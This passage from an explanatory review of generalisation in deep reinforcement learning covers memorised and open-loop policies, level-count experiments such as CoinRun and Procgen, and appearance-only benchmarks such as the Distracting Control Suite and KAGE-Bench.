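Witty and colleagues trained new agents on the altered games to check whether those games were simply harder. These agents earned 77% of the normal reward with segments filled in and 90% with random player positions, so difficulty explains little of the original agents' failure. The check is less useful for the version without enemies, where the new agents earned only 14%. Removing enemies should have made the game easier, so this result suggests that the training went wrong.

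When the Amidar agents failed, they mostly stood still, and often an episode ended before they had crossed a single segment. An agent that had memorised a list of moves would have walked its usual route, which would still have been safe because the enemies follow a fixed timetable, and lost only the points for the segments that were already full. The Amidar agents must have been reacting to the screen, but in a way that failed when the screen looked unfamiliar. Altered starting states can therefore expose a brittle policy without showing that it is open-loop.

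### A blind policy that isn't open-loop

An agent without a camera can still react to its surroundings. In *Blind Precise Assembly*, Bronars, Park and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated robot arm to push a peg into a hole using only readings from its joints. The peg starts in contact with a plate, typically about a centimetre from the hole. The hole's position and the gripper's hold on the peg vary between episodes, and the policy receives no information about either.

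The blind policy's input is the last 0.6 seconds of joint positions and velocities, the gripper's position and motion calculated from them, and the policy's own previous actions. When the peg hits an edge, the joints move differently from how the commands alone would move them, so the joint readings carry information about contact. Bronars and colleagues also trained a visual policy with the same rewards and starting conditions. It received only small colour images from a wrist camera over the same 0.6 seconds. The experiment therefore compares touch alone with sight alone.

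| Successful insertions | Blind policy | Visual policy |
|---|---|---|
| Pegs like those in training | 99.4% | 97.2% |
| Tighter fit | 93.8% | 54.1% |
| Much larger or smaller pegs | 91.9% | 16.4% |
| New, irregular shapes | 36.2% | 3.9% |

All the training pegs had the outline of a running track, with two straight sides and rounded ends. The visual and blind policies did almost equally well on these, though the visual policy was faster, taking 0.44 seconds against the blind policy's 0.80. Their performance differed more on the irregular shapes. Bronars and colleagues think the visual policy had learned to line up visual features that the new pegs lacked, while the blind policy had learned to search in a way that depends less on shape.

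The visual policy had a small network, low-resolution images and only one family of shapes to learn from, so the result doesn't show that vision generalises worse than touch. When screwing nuts onto bolts with much deeper threads than in training, the visual policy was slightly ahead, at 98.8% against 98.2%.

Bronars and colleagues give evidence against the possibility that the blind policy learned to sweep the peg over the plate in a fixed pattern, as some industrial robots do. In simulation, the policy moved the peg a median of 37 millimetres before it went in, while a scripted spiral search needed 95, even though it was given the peg's orientation and the best starting direction. A simple classifier, given the network's internal summary of the recent past, could also identify with 70% accuracy which of seven stages the insertion had reached, compared with 14% for guessing. Training explicitly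 rewarded that summary for predicting contact, which makes this result less surprising.

The remaining test shows that the policy uses this information. The researchers replaced the summary with one from another moment but kept the current joint readings. When the replacement came from a different stage, such as searching instead of inserted, the action changed 1.4 to 1.9 times as much as when it came from the same stage. Swapping summaries between searching near the hole and far from it made almost no difference, so the policy doesn't appear to act on its distance from the hole.

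A version trained on more varied pegs succeeded in 173 of 237 attempts on a real robot. If a robot has joint sensors as well as a camera, a good score with the camera image replaced by noise would show only that it can work without vision. Showing that it is open-loop would require removing the joint readings too.

### Randomness prevents only some memorisation

Sticky actions make it nearly impossible to repeat a long, varied sequence exactly. They don't affect a policy that always sends the same action, such as the run-and-jump policy in *KAGE-Bench*, because repeating the last action changes nothing. They may also have little effect on a slow rhythm like the one that propels Swimmer, because a slight delay hardly matters there.

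Policies that use the screen in the wrong way can also survive sticky actions, which work like the short delay that agent B survived in the pit game. Repeated actions don't move the walls or change the scenery, so an agent that has memorised how each training level looks can still recognise the level and find its place in it after a delay.

*Learning Robust Penetration Testing Policies under Partial Observability* (2025) found memorisation of this kind in a task without images, in which an agent tries to break into simulated computer networks that it can only partly observe. An agent trained with PPO on four fixed networks earned an average reward of 195 on those four but failed on 100 new ones. According to the paper, it had memorised which action should follow each series of observations. A closed-loop policy like this can still be useless on a new network. An agent trained on constantly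 changing networks earned 167 on both old and new ones, so it did less well on familiar networks but no longer relied on recognising them.

Random actions can still help by taking the agent to places it wouldn't otherwise see. When Witty and colleagues began each training episode with 50 random actions, the reward from human starting positions and from the altered boards nearly doubled, and the agent beat the standard one in every test. But random actions can't give an agent new levels, and *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018), which measures overfitting to the training levels of a platform game, reports little success combining them with other ways of reducing it.

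### A protocol for detecting open-loop behaviour

Four tests together can show whether an agent repeats actions without using its observations. Each test should compare the agent's score with the scores of a random policy and the best policy that always takes the same action, because a score is high only if it is well above both.

| Test | If the score stays high | If the score drops |
|---|---|---|
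| Train a new agent on noise instead of images | The task can be done without a picture, so a good score in it is no evidence of perception | The picture helped with learning, or training failed for another reason; the finished policy may still not need it |
| Blank the picture after training | The trained agent can manage without the current picture, by using other sensors, memory or a fixed pattern | Its actions depended on the picture, but possibly on a clock or a cloud |
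| Replay recorded actions from new starting conditions | A fixed sequence is enough under those conditions, though the agent may have used observations to find it | The agent's adjustments mattered, provided that it still succeeds from the same starts when it acts for itself |
| Add sticky actions after training | The agent corrects small timing errors, or the task tolerates them | The agent relied on exact timing, or never learned to recover from a mistake |

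The noise test takes the most compute because it requires training from scratch, and it evaluates the task rather than any particular agent. Running it with more than one algorithm helps rule out the possibility that the scores are equal only because neither agent learned.

Replacing the image with a black screen is easy, but the agent may fail simply because it has never seen anything like it. It is fairer to show the agent images from random moments of earlier episodes, which look normal but don't show the current situation. If the agent receives four frames at a time, all four should come from the same moment. It also helps to compare the agent's actions with and without the real image, because in an easy task the actions can change a lot while the score stays the same. With a physical robot, the experimenter can remove the object instead of the image, and some robot policies still reach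 for it.

Tests that blank the picture are harder to interpret when the agent has memory. Wang, He and colleagues, in *Investigating Memory in RL with POPGym Arcade*, found that unfamiliar input can contaminate an agent's memory and affect its actions long afterwards. If such an agent fails after a brief blank, the cause may be its contaminated memory rather than the missing picture. Blanking the whole episode from the first step at least keeps real and blank images from mixing in its memory.

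For the replay test, the new starts should differ enough to affect the outcome but remain easy for the agent itself. For the sticky test, a second agent trained with sticky actions shows how much of the original score is still attainable. If this second agent does well where the original fails, the unreliable controls haven't made the game too hard.

The strongest evidence that an agent is open-loop is that its score holds up both when it loses all its sensors, including joint readings, and when its recorded actions are replayed from varied starts. The strongest evidence against this is a replay that fails from starts where the agent succeeds. An agent that passes all these tests may still rely on irrelevant background details, such as clouds, or may know only the levels it trained on.

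## Tests on unseen levels and altered games

An agent that has only memorised its training levels should fail on new ones. To test for this, researchers train an agent on a fixed set of levels, then score it without further training on other levels from the same source. By repeating the experiment with more training levels each time, they can see how many an agent needs before it scores as well on new levels as on old ones.

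Most of these experiments use a level generator, a program that turns a number called a seed into a level. The same seed always gives the same level, so researchers can train agents on some seeds and test them on others.

### Mazes with regular and random rewards

In *A Study on Overfitting in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Vinyals and colleagues (2018) trained agents to collect some objects and avoid others in grid mazes. The best possible reward in every maze was 2.1. They trained the agents on 10, 100, 1,000 or 10,000 mazes with A3C, an algorithm that runs many copies of a game in parallel.

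In another version of the task, the level generator gave each object in each training maze a 50% chance of switching from good to bad or from bad to good. These values stayed the same whenever the maze came up again. An object's appearance therefore gave no clue to its value, and to score well, an agent had to recognise the maze and recall which objects to take there.

| Training mazes | Normal rewards, training | Normal rewards, new mazes | Random rewards, training | Random rewards, new mazes |
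|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.1 | −0.1 | 2.1 | −0.6 |
| 100 | 2.1 | 1.2 | 2.1 | −0.6 |
| 1,000 | 2.1 | 2.0 | 2.0 | −0.1 |
| 10,000 | 2.1 | 2.1 | 1.2 | −0.1 |

These are averages for the three agents with the best training scores in the simplest mazes. With normal rewards, every training score is perfect, so these scores can't distinguish an agent that knows only ten mazes from one that can play any maze. With random rewards, these networks can memorise 100 mazes perfectly and 1,000 almost perfectly.

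Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues also tested whether sticky actions would expose memorisation. They trained agents without added randomness, then scored them on the same mazes with sticky actions, random starting positions or both. Agents trained on only ten mazes kept their high scores, although they failed in new mazes. Sticky actions therefore don't detect memorised levels, even though they defeated the Brute. Adding the same randomness during training helped only a little.

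### How many levels an agent needs

Amy Zhang, who led the natural video experiment, ran similar tests on physics tasks. In Zhang, Ballas and Pineau (2018), *A Dissection of Overfitting and Generalization in Continuous Reinforcement Learning*, a seed sets only the starting state and, in some tasks, the position of the goal. One task is to throw a ball into a box. The average reward on 100 unseen seeds rose from −101 after training on one seed to −75 after two and −53 after five, then only to −50 after 100. When the researchers used five boxes and rewarded hits on only one of them, 100 training seeds were no longer enough to close the gap between rewards on training and unseen seeds.

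Generalisation sometimes looked harder when agents worked from images. In Cartpole, where the agent balances a pole on a moving cart, agents given four numbers describing the cart and pole showed no generalisation gap, while agents given images showed a clear one. This is weak evidence about vision, though, because the image agents had hardly learned the task. In the paper's noise-robustness results, they kept the pole up for about 16 to 23 steps when there was no noise, compared with 90 to 146 for agents given the numbers. More training seeds didn't help the image agents. In Acrobot, where the agent swings a two-link pendulum upwards, image agents did about as well as the others, and around ten seeds were enough for both.

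Photographs and handwriting were harder. In one task, an agent uncovered a hidden image one patch at a time until it could name what the image showed. Even after training on 10,000 images, the agent did worse on new images than on those it had trained on, and the gap was larger than for a network that saw the whole image at once. Amy Zhang and colleagues attribute the difference to the many partly uncovered versions of each image.

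The most detailed measurements come from CoinRun, the platform game in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*. The character starts at the far left and must reach a coin at the far right. Touching an obstacle ends the level, and only the coin earns a reward. The researchers trained agents with PPO for 256 million steps on sets ranging from 100 levels to an unlimited supply, and repeated the experiment five times with new training levels. The small network in the table is the three-layer one from the original DQN. The deeper one comes from an algorithm called IMPALA and has residual connections, which let information skip layers.

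| Levels solved in CoinRun (%) | Small network, training | Small network, new | Deeper network, training | Deeper network, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 training levels | 99.5 | 66.8 | 99.4 | 66.6 |
| 500 | 97.9 | 70.5 | 99.2 | 80.3 |
| 2,000 | 92.7 | 75.6 | 97.8 | 90.9 |
| 4,000 | 90.2 | 78.4 | 97.7 | 95.9 |
| 16,000 | 89.2 | 87.6 | 98.0 | 97.8 |
| Unlimited | 90.9 | 90.0 | 98.1 | 98.3 |

Surprisingly, such a simple game takes thousands of levels to learn properly. The small network's gap between training and test scores shrinks by 31 points as the number of training levels rises from 100 to 16,000, but about 10 of those points come from a lower training score rather than better play on new levels. With unlimited levels, both networks have only a small gap, but the deeper one's success rate is 8 points higher.

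Replacing some of the agent's choices with random actions during training helped more here than in the mazes. With 500 training levels, it improved performance on new levels more than any of the standard remedies for overfitting that the researchers tried, such as penalising large weights. They expected the effect to vary greatly from game to game.

In a harder version with many coins and roaming monsters, training on more levels eventually improved the training score too. The score fell from 14.0 with 100 levels to 10.4 with 1,600, then rose to 16.0 with an unlimited supply. In supervised learning, by contrast, a larger training set usually makes the training score worse. The researchers suggest that a large set of levels contains enough easy ones to teach skills that help with the hard ones.

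Procgen extends this approach to 16 games. According to *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (2019), which introduced it, the generator varies each level's layout, its artwork, and where and when objects appear. In the usual procedure, described in *Hyperbolic Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), agents train on the first 200 levels of a game for 25 million steps and are tested on the full range of levels. If the other games resemble CoinRun, 200 levels are few enough to leave a large gap that better methods could narrow. A competition at NeurIPS 2020 also used Procgen. In *Measuring Sample Efficiency and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning Benchmarks* (2021), the organisers wrote that they believed it was the first competition to focus directly on generalisation across a broad set of generated games.

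### Fixed dynamics and changing scenery

New CoinRun levels differ in both obstacles and appearance. To isolate the kind of mistake they had seen in Sonic, Song and colleagues kept the game's dynamics fixed and varied only an irrelevant part of the observation from level to level. They call the resulting failure observational overfitting.

Their linear control problem also shows how much additional training levels help. In the simplest version, the state is a single number s, the agent adds its action a to it, and the cost is ½(s + a)². The best action is therefore −s. In level i, the agent observes s and also a long vector w_i s, which encodes the same number in a way that is peculiar to that level. A linear policy puts a weight k on the plain signal and a vector of weights v on the scenery, so its action is

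a = (k + v·w_i) s.

The policy plays level i perfectly if k + v·w_i = −1. Only k = −1 with v = 0 does so in every possible level. But with a single training level where w₁ has length 1, k = −½ and v = −½w₁ also works. If all the weights start at zero, gradient descent reaches this solution, because both signals predict the right action equally well and the policy's reliance on each grows at the same rate.

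Suppose there are m training levels, and their vectors have length 1 and are at right angles to each other. Gradient descent then arrives at

k = −m/(m + 1) and v·w_i = −1/(m + 1).

These add up to −1 in every training level, so the training cost is zero. In a new level whose vector is at right angles to all the others, v·w is zero and the agent cancels only m/(m + 1) of s, leaving a cost of s²/(2(m + 1)²). This is a quarter of the cost of doing nothing after one training level, and less than 1% after ten.

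This is a special case of a theorem by Song and colleagues, which also covers networks that start from random weights, as real ones do. Some of those weights respond only to scenery that never appears in training. Gradient descent leaves them at their random values, so they disturb the agent's actions in new levels. The error they cause shrinks very slowly as the number of training levels grows.

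In a control problem where the agent acts over many steps, the gap grew roughly with the square root of the length of the scenery vector. Large images with few relevant pixels may widen the gap for a similar reason.

### Whether larger networks memorise more

In the linear problem, Song and colleagues found that larger networks generalised better, although one might expect them to memorise more. They replaced the single matrix of weights with a product of several matrices, which can represent the same policies. Gradient descent then found solutions with smaller overall weights and a smaller generalisation gap. Widening the matrices also helped. Because the set of possible policies was the same, the improvement must come from which of them training reaches.

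They then turned the joint positions of simulated bodies into artificial images. Half of each image used the same encoding in every level, and the other half used an encoding specific to that level. The small DQN network did worst on new levels, the IMPALA network did better, and a larger IMPALA network did best. The networks ranked in the same order in CoinRun, although the artificial images contain no game artwork.

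In another test, the networks received only the level-specific half, so they could do well only by memorising each level. When the underlying task was the linear control problem, the small network could memorise 30 levels but not 50. The IMPALA network could memorise 2 but not 5, and its larger version could not memorise even 2.

By contrast, Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues found that a larger convolutional network could memorise more than the standard one and still do about as well on new mazes. With random rewards and 10,000 training levels, the larger network scored 1.6 in training, compared with 1.2 for the standard one. With normal rewards, it matched the standard network approximately on new mazes and did better than a fully connected network, which has to learn separately what an object means in each position. A convolutional network applies the same filters at every position, which suits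 a game where an object has the same value everywhere.

A network's capacity to memorise therefore doesn't reliably predict what it will do when there is a rule to learn, and size alone doesn't predict generalisation well. Song and colleagues took several networks designed to classify photographs and trained them on 100 CoinRun levels. Nearly all earned a reward of 10 in training, but their rewards on new levels ranged from 3 to 6.5. Three versions of one design, with 50, 101 and 152 layers, scored 5.5, 5.0 and 5.5 on the new levels.

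### Why perfect training can still leave a gap

An agent can fail on new levels even if it ignores the scenery. Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues (2021), in *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult*, give the example of a robot zookeeper that has to find the otters. It can look through the window of every enclosure, which works 95% of the time in any zoo, or read a hand-drawn map. After enough practice in a few zoos, the robot reads their maps perfectly, so training favours the map. But if it misreads more than 5% of the maps in new zoos, looking through the windows would have worked better.

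The map contains all the information the robot needs, but a few training maps aren't enough to determine how to read every other map. At a new zoo, several interpretations are consistent with everything the robot has learned. It can't tell which is correct, so the position of the otters is effectively hidden from the robot.

Ghosh and colleagues tested this idea with a guessing game. An agent sees a picture of a piece of clothing and guesses what it is until it gets it right, losing a point for each wrong guess. Suppose it has at most ten guesses and that, based on the training data, a typical new picture has a 60% chance of being a shirt, a 30% chance of being a coat and a 10% chance of being a dress. The agent always knows the answer for the training pictures.

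| Policy | Average score, training pictures | Average score, new pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat the most likely answer | 0 | −4 |
| Try the answers in order of probability | 0 | −0.5 |
| Pick one of the three at random each time | −2 | −2 |

An agent that repeats its answer has a 40% chance of being wrong ten times, so its expected score is −4. An agent that tries the answers in order loses one point if the picture shows a coat and two if it shows a dress, so its expected score is −0.3 − 0.2 = −0.5. Both policies are perfect in training, so the training reward doesn't favour the better one. Even random guessing, which does worse in training, scores higher than repetition on new pictures.

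DQN learned to repeat its answer. When the picture contains all the relevant information, there is always an optimal policy that gives the same response to the same picture, so the repetition isn't a quirk of DQN. Trying another answer helps only if the first might be wrong, and this agent is never wrong during training. The agent would also need to remember its earlier guesses, which many image-based agents can't do.

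In the formal version, the training data D leave a range of possible environments M. Each new episode draws one of them at random, and the agent observes the state but not which environment it is in. This is a partially observable problem even if every image shows the full state. Ghosh and colleagues prove that a policy's expected return in it equals the policy's expected return at test time,

J_PO(π) = E[ J_M(π) | D ],

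provided that the initial assumptions about which environments are likely were correct. An algorithm that finds the best policy for the training levels is solving a different problem, so better optimisation won't necessarily close the gap.

They conclude that better image processing cannot fully solve the problem, and that agents also need policies that cope well when their networks make mistakes. They propose training several policies together to account for this uncertainty, and report significant gains on several Procgen games. The problem matters less as the number of levels grows, because less uncertainty remains. This fits the CoinRun results, where the deeper network's gap almost disappears after several thousand levels.

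### Atari games made easier

Atari games have no level generator, but researchers can change them by editing the console's memory while the game runs. Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, used this method to build HackAtari, a collection of more than 224 altered versions of over 33 games. Most are meant to be no harder than the original, so extra difficulty should not explain an agent's failure on them.

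In Pong, for instance, the computer-controlled opponent moves its paddle to follow the ball. An agent can work out the ball's height from that paddle, and earlier research by some of the same people found that agents do. In one altered version, the opponent stands still while the ball travels towards the agent. The game looks the same and the ball is still visible, but the opponent's position no longer reveals where the ball is. Blüml and colleagues point out that saliency maps can't detect this shortcut, because they highlight the ball and both paddles, as one would also expect for an agent that follows the ball.

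Other versions stop the cars in Freeway, where a chicken has to cross a road, or remove the dangerous monkeys and coconuts from Kangaroo. Some only recolour objects. In Space Invaders, one version shifts the player's shields by one to three pixels, which people often don't notice.

Blüml and colleagues tested agents on 17 games with one to four alterations each. All the agents had trained on 200 million frames with sticky actions, yet every type did significantly worse on the altered games overall. SCoBot agents, which work from a list of objects instead of pixels, lost the least, at 20%. IMPALA lost a good deal too, but its average stayed above that of expert human players. The researchers conclude that the design of an agent matters more than the learning algorithm. Their data don't fully separate the two, because IMPALA has both its own algorithm and its own network. The CoinRun comparison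 is clearer, because both networks trained with PPO and the IMPALA network still generalised better.

A study with 128 people tested whether the altered games were no harder than the originals. Each person practised one game for 10 to 15 minutes, played it for another 15 minutes and then played an altered version for 15 minutes. People maintained their performance in many of the altered games. The check matters because removing a danger can also remove a source of points. In Kangaroo, the player earns points by punching monkeys, so a lower score without them doesn't necessarily mean worse play.

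The comparison between people and agents isn't quite even, because people could learn during their 15 minutes with the altered game while the agents' networks stayed fixed. Most of the pixel-based agents use algorithms from 2015 to 2018, and none learns a world model. The study shows that shortcuts are common in standard Atari agents, but it is less informative about newer kinds of agent.

### When layout and appearance change together

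A performance gap between old and new levels doesn't show whether an agent failed to see something or failed to plan. Procgen's generator changes the artwork and the layout at the same time. An agent that runs into a spike on a new level may have failed to recognise it, or recognised it and jumped too late.

Either problem can cause a gap without the other. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* includes a maze game in which every square is a wall, an empty space, the goal or the agent. The agent sees only the 9 by 9 area around it, so it has to explore and remember where it has been. After training on 1,000 mazes, agents solved 92% of those but only 68% of new ones, and they needed about 64,000 mazes to reduce the gap to one percentage point. Unfamiliar artwork can't explain this gap, because each type of square looks the same in every maze. In the experiments by Song and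 colleagues, the dynamics never change, so the gap must come from how the agents use their observations.

Averaging results across the altered Atari games raises the same difficulty, because some change only colours while others change how objects behave. Redrawing the same level in a different style would isolate the effect of appearance. Researchers could also retrain only the layers that choose actions, as Hüyük and colleagues did in Pong, and see whether the score on new levels recovers.

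## Benchmarks that change only the appearance

Some benchmarks isolate the effect of appearance by keeping the task fixed and changing only how it looks. The agent controls the same body, faces the same obstacles and earns the same rewards, while the background, colours, lighting or camera position changes.

### Clean training and distractor training

Researchers use these benchmarks in two ways, which are easy to confuse because both test the agent on images unlike any it trained on. In clean training, the agent trains on one plain version of the task and sees distractors only in the test. In distractor training, it trains with distractors and is tested with new ones of the same kind. In the pit game, an agent might train only with the clouds and be tested with a brick wall (clean training), or train with ten backgrounds and be tested with an eleventh (distractor training).

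In the notation of the generalisation gap, clean training means D_train is a single visual configuration. With distractor training, D_train and D_eval are usually separate samples from one collection, such as two sets of videos.

What a failure means depends on how the agent was trained. An agent trained with changing backgrounds had a reason to ignore them, because they changed without affecting its reward. If it fails with new backgrounds, it probably learned to cope only with the ones it had seen. Training on clean images doesn't show an agent which changes to ignore. In the standard Control Suite tasks, as *The Distracting Control Suite* points out, every change in the image reflects a change in something relevant to the task. If an agent trained this way copes with distractors anyway, the ability must come from elsewhere, such as network design, data augmentation or earlier training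 on other images.

Two studies can use the same benchmark with different protocols, and their scores then measure different things. *Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning with ConvNets and Vision Transformers under Data Augmentation* (2021) uses the Distracting Control Suite to test agents that trained in a fixed, clean environment. Freed, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Distractor-Robust Reinforcement Learning via Variational Bisimulation*, treat the suite's distractors as part of the task to be learned, and report separately that what their agents learned carries over to unseen distractors.

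Both protocols are still in use. In *VIGOR*, Park, Myung and colleagues (2026) call clean training the stricter setting and test agents on seven types of distraction, whereas most earlier studies used only background colours and videos. *World-Gymnast* (2026), a study of robot training inside a learned simulator, mixes clean and altered episodes. An image generator added irrelevant objects to the first image in 10% of training episodes, and the test included a separate set of images altered in the same way.

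### Three suites for simulated bodies and robots

The Distracting Control Suite adds three kinds of change to six Control Suite tasks. It plays videos behind the agent's body, recolours everything in the scene and moves the camera. Each change has a strength between 0 and 1, and can stay fixed for an episode or vary smoothly within it.

Its designers tried both protocols. After training without distractions, the best agents lost half their score even when the film made up less than a tenth of its blend with the plain background. Recolouring halved the score only when each colour channel could shift by up to 60% of its full range. Camera changes halved it when the camera could swing by up to 18 degrees and back away by up to 30%. An agent can ignore a background, but it has to adjust for a new camera angle, which changes where its body appears in the picture.

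Training with distractors helped considerably with backgrounds and somewhat with camera changes, but not with colours. As the number of training videos grew, scores on those videos fell, while scores on unseen videos rose and then levelled off.

Combining the three changes lowered scores more than expected from their separate effects. At medium strength, with distractions that moved during the episode, one method kept 52% of its score under camera changes, 91% under colour changes and 83% under video changes. If the effects were independent, it would have kept 0.52 × 0.91 × 0.83, or 39%, under all three together, but it kept only 13%.

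The designers also trained "blind" agents with the camera turned away from the task. In this medium setting, the sighted agents averaged about 100 out of 1,000, barely more than the blind ones, so their score is little evidence that they could perceive the task despite the distractors.

*Generalization in Reinforcement Learning by Soft Data Augmentation* (Hansen and Wang, 2020) introduced the DMControl Generalization Benchmark, in which agents train only in clean environments and are then tested on four altered sets. Two sets randomise the colours of the background, floor and agent's body, one mildly and one strongly. The other two use video, which replaces only the sky in the easier set and the whole background in the harder one. By 2021, researchers considered the mild colour test solved, while the harder video test still left room for improvement.

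Hansen and Wang suspect that agents fail the harder film test because of observational overfitting, the reliance on irrelevant scenery that Song and colleagues described. Missing information could also contribute. The Distracting Control Suite keeps the floor visible in walking tasks because its designers considered the floor relevant, so a film that covers it may hide information the agent needs.

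Yuan, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *RL-ViGen*, extended clean training to five kinds of task: locomotion, table-top manipulation, control of a robotic hand, indoor navigation and driving. They varied colours and textures, lighting, camera position, the structure of the scene and the robot's body. As they acknowledge, changing the scene's structure or the robot's body also changes the available actions or what those actions do. In one driving test, agents trained on highways faced narrow roads, tunnels and roundabouts in heavy rain at sunset. All of them did poorly, but the road layout had changed as well as the appearance, so the result doesn't show that their perception failed.

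In the driving tests, the DrQ algorithm kept some of its performance in new weather and lighting, but this apparent success is also hard to interpret. Yuan and colleagues think DrQ may have learned to use the same distribution of actions whatever the image. If so, it was open-loop, like agent A in the pit game, and changing the weather could not have affected its actions. Blanking the camera would test this.

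### One game drawn in 34 pairs of ways

Cherepanov and colleagues designed KAGE-Bench, presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, to identify which visual change causes a failure. In each 500-step episode, an avatar runs to the right over uneven ground, jumping where it needs to. It can't die, and the episode never ends early. Covering a distance of 490 counts as success, and a perfect run covers about 500. The agent earns reward for covering new ground and loses reward for each jump, for standing still and for time spent.

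The benchmark consists of 34 pairs of visual configurations. The two configurations in each pair differ in one visual parameter, and the researchers train agents on one and test them on the other. They trained ten agents per pair with PPO, each for 25 million steps from a different random seed. The whole experiment takes about 500 GPU-hours because the game runs fast on graphics processors.

The theorem about the combined rule π_ξ(a | s) shows that changing the appearance amounts to swapping one policy over latent states for another in the same game. This is why researchers can attribute a performance gap to the change in appearance. The next latent state depends only on s and a, not on the image, so the sequence of states and actions has the same probabilities as if an agent saw s directly and followed π_ξ. The result therefore applies not only to return but to anything else that depends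 only on that sequence, including distance and success.

The theorem covers only policies that react to the current image. If a policy has memory, its actions also depend on earlier images, so the latent state alone no longer determines the action probabilities. Even then, only the appearance would have changed, so it would still be the cause of the gap.

But the theorem doesn't show why the agent does worse with the new picture. The network may fail to recognise an obstacle, its action layers may respond badly to a familiar obstacle in new surroundings, or the new picture may make the obstacle impossible for any player to see.

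### Which changes cause failures

The table gives average success rates for the six groups of changes.

| What changes in KAGE-Bench | Pairs | Success, training look | Success, new look | Distance lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avatar's appearance | 5 | 0.76 | 0.60 | 2% |
| Extra characters or shapes | 6 | 0.81 | 0.56 | 4% |
| Background | 10 | 0.90 | 0.42 | 30% |
| Colour of the ground | 1 | 0.86 | 0.32 | 4% |
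| Lighting effects | 3 | 0.82 | 0.16 | 21% |
| Image filters | 9 | 0.83 | 0.11 | 12% |

The filters change the whole picture, for instance by making it brighter, adding noise or shifting its colours. Some might hide part of the game, but rotating every hue by 180 degrees loses essentially no information, because a second rotation restores the original colours. This rotation still cut success from 0.86 to 0.01, so missing information can't explain the drop.

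Extra objects mattered mainly when they resembled the avatar. Scattering characters through the level made almost no difference to an agent that controlled a skeleton, even when those characters were also skeletons. When the avatar was a teal circle and seven more teal circles moved around the screen, success dropped from 0.75 to 0.06. Even a person might struggle to pick out the right circle from a single frame. Agents trained with randomly coloured patches over parts of the image reached 0.34, so some of the loss was avoidable.

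### What a varied background teaches

The average success rate for backgrounds is 0.42, but none of the ten pairs is close to it. In all five pairs where agents trained on a black background, they lost more than 92% of their success on the new background. In the other five, they lost less than 19%.

| Training background | Test background | Success, training look | Success, new look | Success lost |
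|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | Purple, lime or indigo | 0.90 | 0.01 | 98.9% |
| Red, green or blue | Purple, lime or indigo | 0.80 | 0.65 | 18.8% |
| Black | 128 images | 0.90 | 0.06 | 93.3% |
| One image | Another image | 0.94 | 0.85 | 9.6% |
| Three images | Another image | 0.77 | 0.78 | none |

The first two rows are the clearest evidence that variety helps, because both use the same test colours. After training on three colours, most agents could handle three others. Song and colleagues found a similar effect in their linear problem, where training did not change weights that responded only to scenery absent from the training data. Training a network only on black may likewise leave its response to purple undetermined.

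The image results are less straightforward. Agents that trained on one image did well on another, even though their background never changed between episodes. A single image contains many colours and edges, and by default it scrolls slowly as the avatar runs, so the agent sees the avatar and the ground against many patches. This could provide much of the variety that a black background lacks. The black-background agents were also tested more broadly, on 128 images instead of one.

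Training on three images removed the loss altogether, but those agents succeeded in only 78% of episodes on the new image, compared with 85% for agents trained on one image. The loss disappeared partly because their success in training was lower too. When the researchers repeated both comparisons with a skeleton avatar, agents trained on three images did better on the new image than agents trained on one, with 98% success against 89%. Going from one image to three therefore has a small and uncertain benefit compared with the large benefit of training on anything other than black.

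### Running far without finishing

Changing the colour of the ground reduced the distance agents covered by only 4%, but it reduced their success by 63%. With a random colour shift at every step, they ran slightly further on average than with the normal picture, yet their success fell from 0.80 to 0.07. Measuring only distance would have missed these failures.

Success is a demanding measure, though. The threshold is 490 and the best possible distance is about 500, so an agent can lose only about ten steps. One that gets stuck briefly at a ledge fails, even if it covers 95% of the distance. When filters cut success from 0.83 to 0.11, most agents still ran to the right. They lost about 12% of their distance, presumably often because they jumped late or not at all.

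The choice of measure matters a lot, as the fixed policy of always pressing right and jump together shows. The policy ignores the image, so its 59% success rate would hold under any visual change. The trained agents' average on the new look was lower than that in five of the six groups and about the same, at 60%, with a new avatar.

The same policy has a very poor return of about −5,000, mostly because it incurs a penalty of 10 for jumping at each of 500 steps. Random actions score −3,892 and never succeed. Even agents that trained on a black background and almost always failed against a noisy one scored −1,979. Cherepanov and colleagues therefore read success and return together. An agent with both high success and a good return must be jumping selectively, which is much better evidence that it uses the picture than success alone.

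### How far the results reach

Nearly all these numbers come from one standard PPO agent. Cherepanov and colleagues also used it to choose the 34 pairs, after a trial run over many visual parameters. They warn against treating the order of the groups as universal. Their results with a second kind of agent, trained with coloured patches, support that warning. These agents did better than the standard ones on seven of the eight hardest pairs, but on the eighth, where the ground turned from cyan to red, their success was 0.04, compared with 0.32 for the standard agents.

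Four other methods never learned the game, even with the appearance used in training, so their robustness remains unknown. The researchers blame augmentations that shift or crop the image, because an agent needs to know exactly where things are on the screen to time its jumps.

Results also varied considerably with the random seed. The agents in all nine filter pairs trained without a filter, but average training success ranged from 0.60 to 1.00 across the pairs, apparently because agents with some seeds never learned to play. This variation makes small differences between pairs, such as the one between one and three training images, hard to trust, but the collapse after training on black is far too large to be due to the seeds.

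The researchers' scoring method makes the gap harder to interpret. They tested every agent about five times during training and kept the highest value of each measure, separately for the training look and the new look. The two values may come from different points in training, and therefore from different policies, while the theorem compares one policy under two looks. The reported gap lies somewhere between the gap when test performance was best and the gap when training performance was best. Someone who had never seen the new look would probably keep the version of the agent with the best training score, whose gap could be larger than the reported one. The researchers chose the maximum because they wanted to know how much transfer was achievable.

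The visual changes in this flat game are deliberately artificial and don't include changes of perspective. *KineBench* (2026) is more realistic, with 20 simulated manipulation tasks, though it evaluates world models for robots instead of agents trained by reinforcement learning. One of its four suites covers new textures, geometries and lighting, which is closer to what a robot might encounter. But a new shape can also require a different grip, so a failure in that suite may not be purely visual.

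In the suites that use video backgrounds, the agent's actions do not affect the background. The Distracting Control Suite includes this condition in its definition of a distraction. An agent could therefore learn to ignore every video in these suites and still rely on scenery that moves as it moves, like the clouds in Sonic. Detecting this reliance requires a background that follows the agent's progress during training but not during the test.

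## Training agents to ignore distractors

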